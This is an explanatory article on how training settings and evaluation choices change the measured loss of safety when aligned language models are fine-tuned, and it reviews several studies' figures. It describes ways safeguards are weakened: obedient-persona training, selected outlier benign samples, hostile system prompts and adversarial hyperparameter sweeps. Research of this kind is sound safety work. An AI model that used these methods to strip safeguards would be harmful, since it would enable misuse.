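# How hyperparameter choice changes the conclusions of fine-tuning safety experiments

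## What does a fine-tuning safety experiment measure?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained machine-learning model on new data. A business might take a large language model, a program that learned to write by predicting text, and train it on a few thousand of its own customer letters. The extra training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers also fine-tune their own chat models before release to make them refuse to help with malware, fraud or weapons. A safety property trained into the weights in this way is a safeguard, and later training can weaken it even when the new data are harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found this in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), and *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports it for more recent models.

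A fine-tuning safety experiment measures how much of a model's safeguards remain after fine-tuning. The experimenter first chooses the hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the size of each weight update and the length of training. The measured loss of safety depends on these choices, so the same model can look robust in one laboratory and fragile in another. Developers rely on these measurements when deciding whether to publish a model's weights, and policymakers also use them.

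### One experiment from start to finish

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, a seven-billion-weight model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests and released for download. They used Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers, and removed 1,902 examples that touched on safety, which left about 50,000. Each example held a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), a user's message and the response the model should learn to give. Training adjusted the weights to make those responses more probable, by minimising the sum of −log p(response | system prompt, message) over all examples.

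The researchers followed the model's official recipe, trained on the data once, and saved the changed weights as a checkpoint. They then gave the checkpoint and the original model the same 330 harmful requests, thirty for each of eleven kinds of use that OpenAI's or Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, using a prompt that contained the usage policy, the request, the response and a marking guide. The harmfulness rate in this experiment is the share of responses that scored 5. It rose from 0.3% (1 of 330) before fine-tuning to 16.1% (53 of 330) after.

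A different judge could have produced a different number from the same responses. The crudest judge is a list of phrases. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports a measure of this kind alongside a judge model's score, counting any response that contains a string such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal and all others as successful attacks. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model trained to recognise when a response fulfils an unsafe request. The makers of SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 such requests, trained this judge on 2,640 hand-labelled examples. Meta's Llama Guard classifies content as safe or unsafe. A response that engages with a dangerous question but only explains the risks can therefore count as compliance under the SORRY-Bench judge and as safe under Llama Guard.

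A harmfulness rate is also a poor measure of lost safety when it rises because the judge marks incoherent answers as unsafe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned models on multiple-choice science questions. Some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard marked many of those letters unsafe. The measured harmfulness rate of one model, Qwen-3-4b, rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, and the team attributes such jumps to lost coherence.

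### What each setting does

Training proceeds in steps. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, write the basic step, known as stochastic gradient descent, like this:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · (1/n) · Σ ∇ℓ(x, wₜ)

Here wₜ stands for the weights after t steps, and ℓ(x, w) is the loss, which measures how badly the model does on example x. For a chat model, the loss is the −log p above. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The sum runs over a batch of n examples.

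Doubling the learning rate η doubles the length of the next step. A larger batch size n gives a steadier direction because the quirks of single examples average out. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset.

A schedule changes the learning rate during training, for instance by lowering it along a cosine curve. Many schedules start with a warm-up, in which the rate rises from a low value to its full one. Goyal and colleagues used warm-up because the network changes rapidly at the start of training, when large steps do the most harm.

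The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into steps. With momentum, for example, each step follows a running total in which older gradients count for less. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, tracks the recent size of each weight's gradient and uses it to scale that weight's step. The formula above simplifies these updates, but the learning rate still multiplies the step.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts all 16.8 million numbers. LoRA instead trains two thin matrices, one of 4,096 by r and one of r by 4,096, and adds their product to the original matrix. At rank r = 16, the two matrices hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original. The experimenter chooses the rank and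 which layers receive the additions.

Learning rates do not carry over between full fine-tuning and LoRA. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, a guide from an AI company that offers fine-tuning, LoRA typically needs a rate 20 to 100 times larger than full fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for their full fine-tuning on Alpaca, and Fraser and colleagues used the same rate with LoRA. By the primer's rule of thumb, that rate is a milder setting for LoRA than for full fine-tuning.

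The seed is the number from which the software derives its random choices, such as the order of the training examples and the starting values of LoRA's added matrices. A run's configuration is everything else that determines the run: the data, the hyperparameters, the training code and the prompt template, which is the standard text placed around each message.

### Counting the steps

The number of steps in an epoch is the number of examples divided by the batch size, rounded up. Fraser and colleagues trained on 14,624 examples at batch size 64. That makes 228 full batches and one batch of 32, so an epoch takes 229 steps and five epochs take 1,145.

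Many comparisons between datasets also differ in the number of training steps. Besides Alpaca, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on Dolly, a set of 14,624 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks. Both runs lasted one epoch at batch size 128, which makes 115 steps for Dolly and about 390 for Alpaca. The harmfulness rate was 12.1% after Dolly and 16.1% after Alpaca. Alpaca's content may do more damage, or the difference may come from training for more than three times as many steps, and we can't tell which from these two runs.

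Fraser and colleagues warn of this confusion, and cut Alpaca to a random 14,624 examples to match the number in Dolly. Dolly still contained more text. When the team repeated part of the work through OpenAI's paid service, a run on Dolly cost $37.95 and a run on the trimmed Alpaca cost $17.42, because Dolly has more tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

Batch size raises a similar problem because, with the number of epochs fixed, a batch k times larger means k times fewer steps, as *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017) notes. One pass through Alpaca takes about 3,125 steps at batch size 16 and about 390 at 128. Goyal and colleagues compensate by multiplying the learning rate by k. With batch size n and learning rate η, k small steps subtract η/n times a sum of kn gradients, while one large step at a new rate η̂ subtracts η̂/(kn) times a sum over the same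 kn examples. If the gradients hardly change during the k small steps, both methods reach the same weights only when η̂ = kη.

They call that condition a strong assumption, and they tested the rule on image models trained with momentum, so it may not hold for a language model trained with AdamW. Whether or not the rule holds, changing only the batch size changes both the noise in each step and the number of steps.

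### Three conclusions, three standards of evidence

Researchers use these experiments to argue that fine-tuning harms safety, that the harm is of a certain size, or that one model or defence is more robust than another. A defence is a method meant to make a safeguard survive later fine-tuning. Durability, or tamper resistance, is how well the safeguard survives.

To show that fine-tuning does harm, an experiment has to compare responses to the same requests before and after fine-tuning, and find a difference too large to be chance. The system prompts have to match too. Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt in training and testing, which matters because the original Llama model scored 0.3% under Alpaca's system prompt and 0.6% under Dolly's. A jump from one harmful response to 53 is too large to be chance. Smaller changes are less certain, and their direction can depend on the test.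 Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics. With the same judge scoring both tests, the fine-tuned model was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent, another set of harmful requests.

Showing how much fine-tuning raises harmfulness takes more evidence than showing that it does. If the 330 requests are a random sample of harmful requests in general, the 16.1% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. That margin accounts only for the choice of requests. The figure also comes from one learning rate, one batch size and one training run, so until somebody varies those, the claim that "benign fine-tuning raises harmfulness by 16 points" applies only to that configuration.

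Comparisons are harder still, because both measurements carry error and the difference between them is often small. The gap between Alpaca and Dolly was 4.0 points, with a margin of error of about 5.3 points if the two rates are treated as independent samples. The actual margin is probably somewhat smaller, since the requests were the same. So although the data clearly show harm, they can't establish which dataset caused more of it, even before accounting for the number of training steps. Fraser and colleagues therefore ask for uncertainty estimates, especially when researchers call one model "safer" or one mitigation "more effective".

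A ranking of models or defences also has to hold up when the settings change, since a learning rate that is mild for one model may be severe for another. Published figures seldom allow that check. SafeLoRA and SaLoRA are both variants of LoRA designed to preserve safety, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that the papers behind them used different layers, ranks, learning rates, numbers of epochs, test questions and judges. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, a common test suite for such methods, call comparisons between defences inconclusive for the same sort of reason. Even two experiments on identical data can have little else in common, as the Dolly runs show:

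| | Qi and colleagues | Fraser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
| Method | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 |
| Epochs | 1 | 5 |
| Total steps | 115 | 1,145 |
| Test requests | 330 | 440 |
| Judge | GPT-4; only the top score counts as harmful | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B; any fulfilled request counts |

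### What it means to repeat the experiment

The way to repeat a test that takes the least compute is to send the same requests to the same checkpoint again. Language models normally pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick a token other than the most likely one. Fraser and colleagues tested single checkpoints five times at temperature 0.7. In one case, a fine-tuned Llama model refused a request for abuse aimed at Asian students and scolded the user, but produced xenophobic remarks when asked again. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, which removes almost all of this variation.

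Rerunning training with a new seed keeps the configuration the same but changes the order of the examples, so training ends at different weights. Fraser and colleagues trained five models for every pairing of base model and dataset. When they tested these models at temperature 0, any spread in the results came from training alone, while at 0.7 randomness in generation added to it.

Changing the configuration tests how widely a conclusion holds. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried four LoRA settings, combining two ranks with two choices of layers, for each of four models and five datasets. The shaded bands in their plots show the standard deviation across those settings. In the plots of Fraser and colleagues, some bands show the range from the lowest to the highest of five seeds, and others show the variation across five tests of one checkpoint. A reader who skips the captions could easily mistake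 all of these for the same kind of error bar.

Repeated tests, new training seeds and different learning rates reveal different kinds of variation, and confusing them leads to false confidence. Five tests of one checkpoint can give a precise average even if that checkpoint happened to come out unusually safe, which only new training runs would reveal. New seeds can't show whether the result holds at another learning rate. Checkpoints saved after each epoch of a single run don't count as separate runs, since each continues from the one before.

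### Accident and intent

The configurations an experiment should test depend on who is assumed to be doing the fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues call it accidental tampering when a developer adapts a model for an honest purpose and unknowingly weakens its safeguards, and malicious tampering when the aim is to induce harmful behaviour. An ordinary user picks settings that suit the task, often the recommended ones, while an adversary can run a sweep, a systematic search over many configurations, and keep the checkpoint that complies most with harmful requests.

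In their tests of LoRA and similar methods, Qi and colleagues used the officially recommended hyperparameters for benign data, but searched for the ones that worked best for data designed to break the safeguards. This choice can have a large effect on the reported number. Suppose nine configurations out of ten leave a harmfulness rate of 5% and the tenth leaves 80%. A user who picks one at random faces 12.5% on average, while an adversary who tries all ten gets 80%. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls the user's case an average-case safety problem and the adversary's a worst-case security problem.

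An attacker could deliberately seek out the innocent-looking examples that damage safety most, so harmless training data do not prove harmless intent. Experiments also test safeguards other than refusal. Some defences try to remove hazardous knowledge from the model, and researchers test these with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biological weapons. Guessing among four options gives a score of about 25%, so a score well above that after fine-tuning suggests the model can access the knowledge again.

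A claim that a safeguard is durable against an adversary needs to state the training budget, which is the amount of fine-tuning the test allows. Qi and colleagues (2024) compare this to the rating of household safes, where a TL-15 certificate means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for fifteen minutes. These tests may also impose a utility constraint, which discards checkpoints that have lost too much general ability. Hossain and colleagues set the limit at a 10% relative drop on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, because a model that agrees to every request but can no longer carry any of them out may offer an attacker little practical help.

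## How far do the training settings move the measured loss of safety?

The 16.1% harmfulness rate that Qi and colleagues measured for Llama-2-7b-Chat in 2023, after one pass through Alpaca, came from the official recipe, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128. They also ran the experiment at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and with three smaller batch sizes, and kept the data and the test the same. The original model had scored 0.3%, and the eight fine-tuned models scored as follows:

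| Learning rate | Batch size 16 | Batch size 32 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

The model fulfils 15.8% of harmful requests in the least harmful run and 46.4% in the most harmful, almost three times as many. None of these settings is unusual. Someone whose graphics card cannot hold 128 examples at once may well train on 16 at a time, and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ is only two and a half times the official one. Benign fine-tuning damaged this model's safeguards in all eight runs, but how severe the damage looks depends on which run a paper reports.

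### Learning rate and batch size

Raising the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ roughly doubled the harmfulness rate at every batch size. The smallest of the four increases was 15.7 points, well beyond the margin of error of about 6 points from the choice of test requests. Cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 added less, 7.5 points at the lower learning rate and 12.2 at the higher one. Cutting it from 128 to 64 slightly lowered the rate. Qi and colleagues report only one figure for each combination of settings, so some of each difference may come from the random seed.

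Smaller batches mean more steps, but the number of steps does not explain all the results in the table. The run at 2 × 10⁻⁵ with batch size 16 ended at 23.6% after about 3,125 steps, while the run at 5 × 10⁻⁵ with batch size 128 ended higher, at 34.2%, after only about 390.

The scaling rule of Goyal and colleagues, which keeps the ratio of learning rate to batch size constant, does not predict the harmfulness rate any better. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batch size 128, the ratio is 3.9 × 10⁻⁷, which lies between the ratios for the lower learning rate at batch size 64 (3.1 × 10⁻⁷) and batch size 32 (6.3 × 10⁻⁷). Those two runs gave harmfulness rates of 15.8% and 20.6%, so the rule predicts a rate between them, but the measured rate was 34.2%. This failure is not very surprising, because the rule was tested on image models. Still, a researcher who changes the batch size and adjusts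 the learning rate by this rule may also change the safety result.

The choice of test can change the measured loss of safety as much as the choice of settings. Qi and colleagues also gave the checkpoint from the official recipe the 520 harmful instructions of AdvBench, a public test set, and judged the responses by a list of refusal phrases. By that measure, the rate was 5.2% instead of 16.1%.

### Longer training can raise the rate or lower it

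Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca for five epochs (passes through the data) raised its harmfulness rate less than fine-tuning for one. The rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after one epoch, but was 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. The 8.8-point difference between one and five epochs is slightly larger than the margin of error, which is about 7 points. For Llama, the rates after one, three and five epochs were 16.1%, 16.7% and 13.0%, differences small enough to be chance.

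A second dataset in the same paper gave the opposite result. It held ten hand-written conversations, none harmful on its face, in which the model takes on the persona of an absolutely obedient assistant. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0% before this training, 7.3% after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Llama reached 54.2% after three epochs, 72.1% after five and 68.2% after ten. With 100 openly harmful examples instead, the number of epochs made little difference. Depending on the dataset, the paper could support the claim that longer training makes models less safe, makes them safer, or has little effect.

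Part of the conflict may come from measuring training in epochs. For Llama, an epoch on the ten persona examples is one step, because they fit into a single batch, while an epoch on Alpaca is about 390 steps. Ten epochs of persona training are less than 3% of one pass through Alpaca. The persona figures could show a steep early loss of safety, and the Alpaca figures could show what happens long after it. Llama's persona results are consistent with this, since they level off between five and ten epochs. Measurements from within the first Alpaca epoch would test the idea, but the published figures begin at the end of that epoch.

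Qi and colleagues suggest another reason for the fall on Alpaca: overfitting (learning the training examples too closely) also makes the model's answers to harmful requests worse. Such a model would be less useful to an attacker but no more cautious. Results from the phrase list, which they used here as a second judge, give some reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. The list counts any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, however clumsy, so a pure loss of ability should leave the harmful share unchanged. Yet for GPT-3.5 Turbo that share fell from 44.5% after one epoch to 37.3% after five, nearly as large a fall as with GPT-4 as the judge. This is weak evidence, since the drop is about the size of its margin of error, but it points towards more refusals and warnings as well as worse answers.

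The prompts differ too. In the persona experiment, every test request came with the system prompt from training and the same opening words as the training examples, so the test measured behaviour tied to that wording. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025) showed how much the prompt can matter in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned three chat models on small sets of harmful examples, repeated each run three times, and used a trained classifier to judge the models' responses to 50 harmful requests. With LoRA and no special prompt, one set of ten examples raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmfulness rate by only 6.0 points. With a hostile system prompt in both training and testing, the same ten examples raised it by 61.3 points, and with a different hostile prompt by 83.3. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, which already fulfilled 64% of the requests before fine-tuning, the same prompts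 made the increase slightly smaller.

The learning-rate schedule may also affect the result. If the learning rate declines during a run, it stays high for longer in a five-epoch run than in a one-epoch run. A checkpoint saved after the first of five epochs then differs from the final model of a one-epoch run, even though both have seen the same data once. This can't be checked for GPT-3.5 Turbo, because OpenAI's service let the researchers set only the number of epochs.

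The persona and Alpaca experiments differ in data, number of steps and prompt, so these results cannot show which difference reverses the trend. The number of steps seems like the first thing to test because it differs so much.

### How much data, and in what batches

If the content of the data can reverse the effect of longer training, it may also reverse the effects of other settings. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, selected 100 examples from Dolly or Alpaca that were harmless to read but statistical outliers for the model. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat only on these examples and tested it on the same 330 requests as Qi and colleagues. A judge scored the responses from 1 (safe) to 5. The model averaged 1.18 before fine-tuning, 1.21 after training on 100 random Dolly examples, 3.71 after training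 on 100 selected ones, and 1.61 after training on all of Dolly. With everything else equal, the choice of 100 harmless examples can determine whether an experiment finds any damage to safety.

On the selected examples, the score rose with the learning rate and levelled off above about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Guan and colleagues conclude that a conservative learning rate could serve as a simple protection, which agrees with the Alpaca grid on the direction of the effect.

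The effect of batch size was different. The team tried batches of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 and found the most harm between 10 and 20, whereas on Alpaca the smallest batch had done the most damage. Their usual run lasted five epochs, which on 100 examples means 250 steps at batch size 2 and only 15 at batch size 40. Fifteen steps may be too few to do the full damage, and 250 steps on so little data may bring on the kind of decline seen after long training on Alpaca. This is a guess, because no run separates batch size from the number of steps.

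In a second experiment, Guan and colleagues mixed a small share of the selected examples into 2,000 ordinary Dolly examples and trained for one epoch. Here smaller batches did much more harm, as they had on Alpaca. They warn that users with modest hardware, who must train in small batches, may end up with less safe models without knowing it.

The number of examples has no steady effect either. With selected Dolly data, harm peaked at around 50 to 100 examples and declined as the team added more. Guan and colleagues suspect dilution, because each larger set adds examples that the selection method ranked lower. The curve therefore reflects both the amount of data and its content. For openly harmful data, Qi and colleagues found that Llama's harmfulness rate rose from 50.0% with ten examples to 80.3% with fifty, and was 80.0% with a hundred. GPT-3.5 Turbo was already at 88.8% with ten. Every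 run lasted five epochs, so the larger sets also meant more training steps, which may explain Llama's rise as much as the extra examples do.

### When the learning rate is too high

The learning rates in the Alpaca grid span a factor of 2.5. Gong and colleagues tested rates spanning a factor of 10,000, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹, together with seven training lengths between one and ten epochs. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on sets of ten and a hundred harmful examples, using LoRA and five other methods that train a small number of weights.

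The trend reverses at the top of that range. When the learning rate was far too large, LoRA and a close relative of it severely damaged the model's general ability, and measured harmfulness fell to nearly 0%. A model that produces gibberish fulfils no harmful requests, so by this measure it looks as safe as the original. A different judge might have classified the gibberish as harmful, as Llama Guard did with single-letter answers. A harmfulness rate at extreme settings therefore means little without a measure of general ability.

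Gong and colleagues find that the effectiveness of these attacks depends on the dataset, the method and the hyperparameters, and results for Llama range from nearly 0% to about 90%. They nevertheless conclude that attacks of this kind show "low sensitivity to hyperparameter settings". The claim makes more sense for an attacker, who would not have needed to tune carefully because many combinations did serious damage, especially with a hundred examples instead of ten. The sensitivity is high for a researcher who runs one configuration and publishes the result.

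### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Many users train with LoRA because it needs less memory, so it would be useful to know whether it spares the safeguards. Qi and colleagues compared full fine-tuning of Llama with LoRA and with two other methods that freeze the original weights. LLaMA-Adapter inserts small trainable modules into the network, and prefix tuning learns a set of vectors that act like an invisible opening to every prompt. The harmfulness rates were:

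| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LLaMA-Adapter | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 16.1% | 25.2% | 26.4% | 24.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | 80.0% | 80.6% | 67.6% | 42.4% |
| 10 persona examples | 72.1% | 67.3% | 13.9% | 0% |

These results don't show whether LoRA or full fine-tuning is safer for benign data. The lighter methods look more damaging in the Alpaca row, but full fine-tuning used a batch size of 128 there, while the other three methods used 16. In the grid at the start of this section, full fine-tuning at batch size 16 gave 23.6%, which reduces LoRA's excess from 9.1 points to 1.6, well within chance. The learning rates still differ, at 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. LoRA's rate is five times larger, but the rule of thumb from Thinking Machines calls for 20 to 100 times, so LoRA may have been trained more gently.

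On the harmful and persona examples, for which the researchers had tuned the settings of each lighter method, LoRA reduced safety as much as full fine-tuning or nearly as much, while prefix tuning reduced it far less. Prefix tuning therefore looks less safe than full fine-tuning on Alpaca but much safer on the persona examples, where it had no measurable effect.

Gong and colleagues made the same comparison with three runs per cell and harmful examples from two public collections, here called A and B. The figures show how many percentage points Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmfulness rate rose above its original 2.0%, with the standard deviation across the three runs:

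| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Collection A, 100 examples | 59.3 ± 4.6 | 73.3 ± 6.4 |
| Collection A, 10 examples | 32.0 ± 5.3 | 6.0 ± 3.5 |
| Collection B, 100 examples | 85.3 ± 6.1 | 86.0 ± 3.5 |
| Collection B, 10 examples | 41.3 ± 4.2 | 88.7 ± 5.0 |

With ten examples from collection A, full fine-tuning did five times as much damage as LoRA, but with ten from collection B, LoRA did twice as much as full fine-tuning. The spread between runs is far too small to account for either gap. But each method ran at only one default configuration, and a learning rate that suits a hundred examples may not suit ten, so the reversal could reflect the defaults rather than the methods. On Mistral, the two methods differed by no more than about three points on any dataset. This is weak evidence that they do similar damage, because Mistral starts at 64% and can rise by at most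 36 points.

The team also fine-tuned the models on 1,000 harmless maths problems. Llama's harmfulness rate rose by 8.0 points with either method. Mistral's rose by 26.0 points with full fine-tuning and 16.0 with LoRA, but full fine-tuning also improved its accuracy on a maths test more, by 7.0 points against 1.9. LoRA may have preserved more of Mistral's safety only because it changed the model less. That explanation fits Llama less well, since full fine-tuning also improved its maths more (5.6 points against 1.9) but raised its harmfulness rate by the same amount as LoRA. Comparing the methods at equal improvement in maths would show whether LoRA has any other advantage.

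### What carries over from one study to the next

Gong and colleagues reused the ten persona examples on the same Llama model, which gives a rough check on whether the result holds in a different setup. Qi and colleagues measured 72.1% after five epochs of full fine-tuning, while Gong and colleagues got 14.0% with full fine-tuning and 39.3% with LoRA. Gong and colleagues used different test requests and a different judge. By default, they also removed the system prompt during testing, which probably matters a great deal because the training ties obedience to a particular prompt.

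The results of benign fine-tuning don't always reproduce, even with the same training data. After training Llama-2-7b-Chat on all of Alpaca, Qi and colleagues report an average judge score of 1.79, while Guan and colleagues report 1.38, averaged over three runs on the same 330 requests. A more lenient judge doesn't obviously explain the lower score, because the original model scored slightly higher in Guan and colleagues' study (1.18) than in Qi and colleagues' (1.05). For Dolly, both teams reported 1.61.

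*Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) tested a defence on five newer models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 families, with ordinary fine-tuning as the comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning for twenty epochs on 300 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful responses from below 9% to between 96.3% and 97.3% in all five. The models look equally fragile at this setting because each is close to the maximum. The training and test examples both came from HEx-PHI, the published form of the 330 requests that Qi and colleagues wrote, so they probably overlap. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, since the same models also did badly on other sets of harmful requests. When Goel and colleagues trained on 100 persona examples instead, again for twenty epochs, the five models ended between 4.3% and 22.8%, far below the 72.1% and 87.3% that ten such examples had produced in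 Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The newer models may resist this kind of training better, but the length of training and the number of examples also differed.

The learning rate has the most consistent effect. Within the range where the model stays coherent, a higher rate made the model more harmful, both on Alpaca and on Guan and colleagues' selected examples. Guan and colleagues found an exception when they first damaged the model with 100 selected examples and then trained it on 2,000 clinical questions and answers. A higher learning rate in the second stage made the final model safer, lowering the average score from 3.39 at 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.78 at 2 × 10⁻⁵. A model trained only on the clinical data scored 1.31. A higher rate seems to strengthen whatever effect the current data have, which in this case was to overwrite the earlier damage.

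Batch size, training length and the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning have no such consistent effect. Each raised the measured harm in one experiment and lowered it in another, usually when the dataset changed. The size of the learning-rate effect on current models is also uncertain, because the Alpaca grid, the selected-example curves and the sweep by Gong and colleagues all used Llama-2-7b-Chat, a 2023 model.

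## How much does the result vary when the settings stay the same?

To tell whether a new learning rate changed a result, a researcher must know how much the result varies when the learning rate stays the same. Many of the experiments described so far can't be used to measure this variation, because the researchers trained each configuration only once. Fraser and colleagues could measure it because they used five seeds for each pairing of their two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, with Dolly and the trimmed Alpaca. They saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, for a total of 100, and made another 50 by training Llama on its own answers. They tested every checkpoint on the 440 requests of SORRY-Bench.

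### Five runs of one configuration

In all four pairings, fine-tuning made the models fulfil far more harmful requests than the originals with every seed, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly, one seed gave a harmfulness rate of 73% and another gave 82%. The team apparently measured this at temperature 0.7, so the nine-point difference includes randomness in the responses as well as in the training.

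Testing the same checkpoint five times at that temperature also gave different rates, which generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Fraser and colleagues warn that a researcher who runs the test once may draw a different conclusion depending on chance.

Averaged over the seeds, Llama's harmfulness rate was always higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0, while temperature had no visible effect on Mistral's. Llama's ranges at the two temperatures overlapped enough that a team using only one seed could have found the opposite. With more epochs, the harmfulness rate rose or stayed level in all four pairings, whereas Qi and colleagues had seen it fall for GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca.

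It isn't clear whether these models were instruction-tuned. The paper says they were, but it links to Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, which are base models. The instruction-tuned versions have "Instruct" in their names. Base models have learned to continue text but have had little or no training in following instructions or refusing them, so if the experiments used them, there were few safeguards to lose. A base model may respond to a harmful request by rambling, which the judge would not count as fulfilling it. Fine-tuning on Dolly then teaches the model to answer whatever it is asked, so the rise in harmfulness would mostly come from the model learning to follow instructions. The nine-point spread would still be real, but it would measure how consistently training teaches a model to answer. The loss of an existing safeguard might vary more or less.

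A later study from the same institution gives some reason to take this seriously. Vishnubhotla and colleagues state that they started from instruction-tuned chat versions, and only one of their four models, Llama-3.2-1B, became more harmful on average. The two models with eight billion weights were about as harmful after fine-tuning as before. The later study also used different datasets and relied mainly on a different judge, so its results can't show which checkpoints the earlier study used.

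### Randomness in the responses

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four chat models, as their developers had released them, on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered each request five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge model classified the responses as refusals, partial answers or full compliance. Across all twenty responses, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one verdict, depending on the model. Among the five responses at temperature 1, the verdicts differed on 13% to 24% of requests. At temperature 0, they still differed on 5% to 12%, which Larsen attributes to tiny differences in the graphics processors' arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judge.

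The total varies less than the individual verdicts, because flips towards compliance and flips towards refusal partly offset each other. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports a standard deviation of up to 4.8 percentage points in the share of safe responses across five generation seeds on a test of 100 attack prompts. This kind of noise shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so 4.8 points would fall to about 2.3 on 440 prompts.

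Lowering the temperature to get steadier numbers can shift the measured harmfulness rate, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against it. Suppose a model fulfils a certain request 40% of the time at its normal temperature. At temperature 0 it will, roughly speaking, always refuse, so the request counts as 0 instead of 0.4. A request that the model fulfils 60% of the time counts as 1 instead of 0.6. The measured rate can therefore move up or down, depending on whether the model more often fulfils or refuses the requests it answers inconsistently. This might be why temperature affected Llama and not Mistral, though nobody has tested that. Larsen found the fewest fully compliant responses at temperature 1, the reverse of the Llama result, and suspects that the models had become less coherent.

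### The choice of requests

Another set of requests would have given another number, which is why the earlier results came with margins of error. These rest on the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. If a model fulfils a share p of n requests, the usual binomial formula puts it at:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.77 × 0.23/440) ≈ 0.020

So a rate of 77%, near the middle of the range for Llama on Dolly, has a standard error of two percentage points. It would be natural to expect two runs of the same configuration to differ by about this much, but if only the responses varied, they should differ by less. Let x be the probability that the model fulfils a given request. Miller's breakdown of the variance, applied to yes-or-no verdicts, is:

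p(1 − p)/n = Var(x)/n + E[x(1 − x)]/n

The Var(x) term comes from the choice of requests, since some are easier to refuse than others, and the E[x(1 − x)] term comes from randomness in the responses. When all runs face the same 440 requests, an unusually provocative set raises every run's rate, so only randomness in the responses can make the rates differ.

Suppose the model always fulfils 284 of the requests, never fulfils 46, and has a 50% chance of fulfilling each of the other 110. The average is still 77%, but repeated tests have a standard deviation of only 1.2 points. Five tests would typically span about three points from lowest to highest. Under these assumptions, a spread of nine points is far too wide to come from random variation in the responses alone, so the training seed must be responsible for much of it.

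The runs all use the same requests, so repeating them doesn't show how much the rate would change with different requests. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52, and each model gives the same answers every time. Repeating the test shows no noise, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the models' order.

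When two models are tested on the same requests, comparing them request by request (a paired comparison) is more precise than comparing their total scores. Wang examined a very large number of model pairs and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. With 440 requests, two checkpoints scoring near 77% therefore have to differ by more than about 4 points for the gap to be statistically significant, compared with 5.6 points if the researcher compares only the totals.

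Miller estimates that, under plausible assumptions, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes nearly 1,000 questions. Many safety tests are smaller. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that common test sets hold 100 to 500 harmful requests, and that some papers use as few as 40. If a model fulfils 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. The paper acknowledges that even a small set can show a large effect, and that larger sets are expensive when each request needs a long search for a successful attack.

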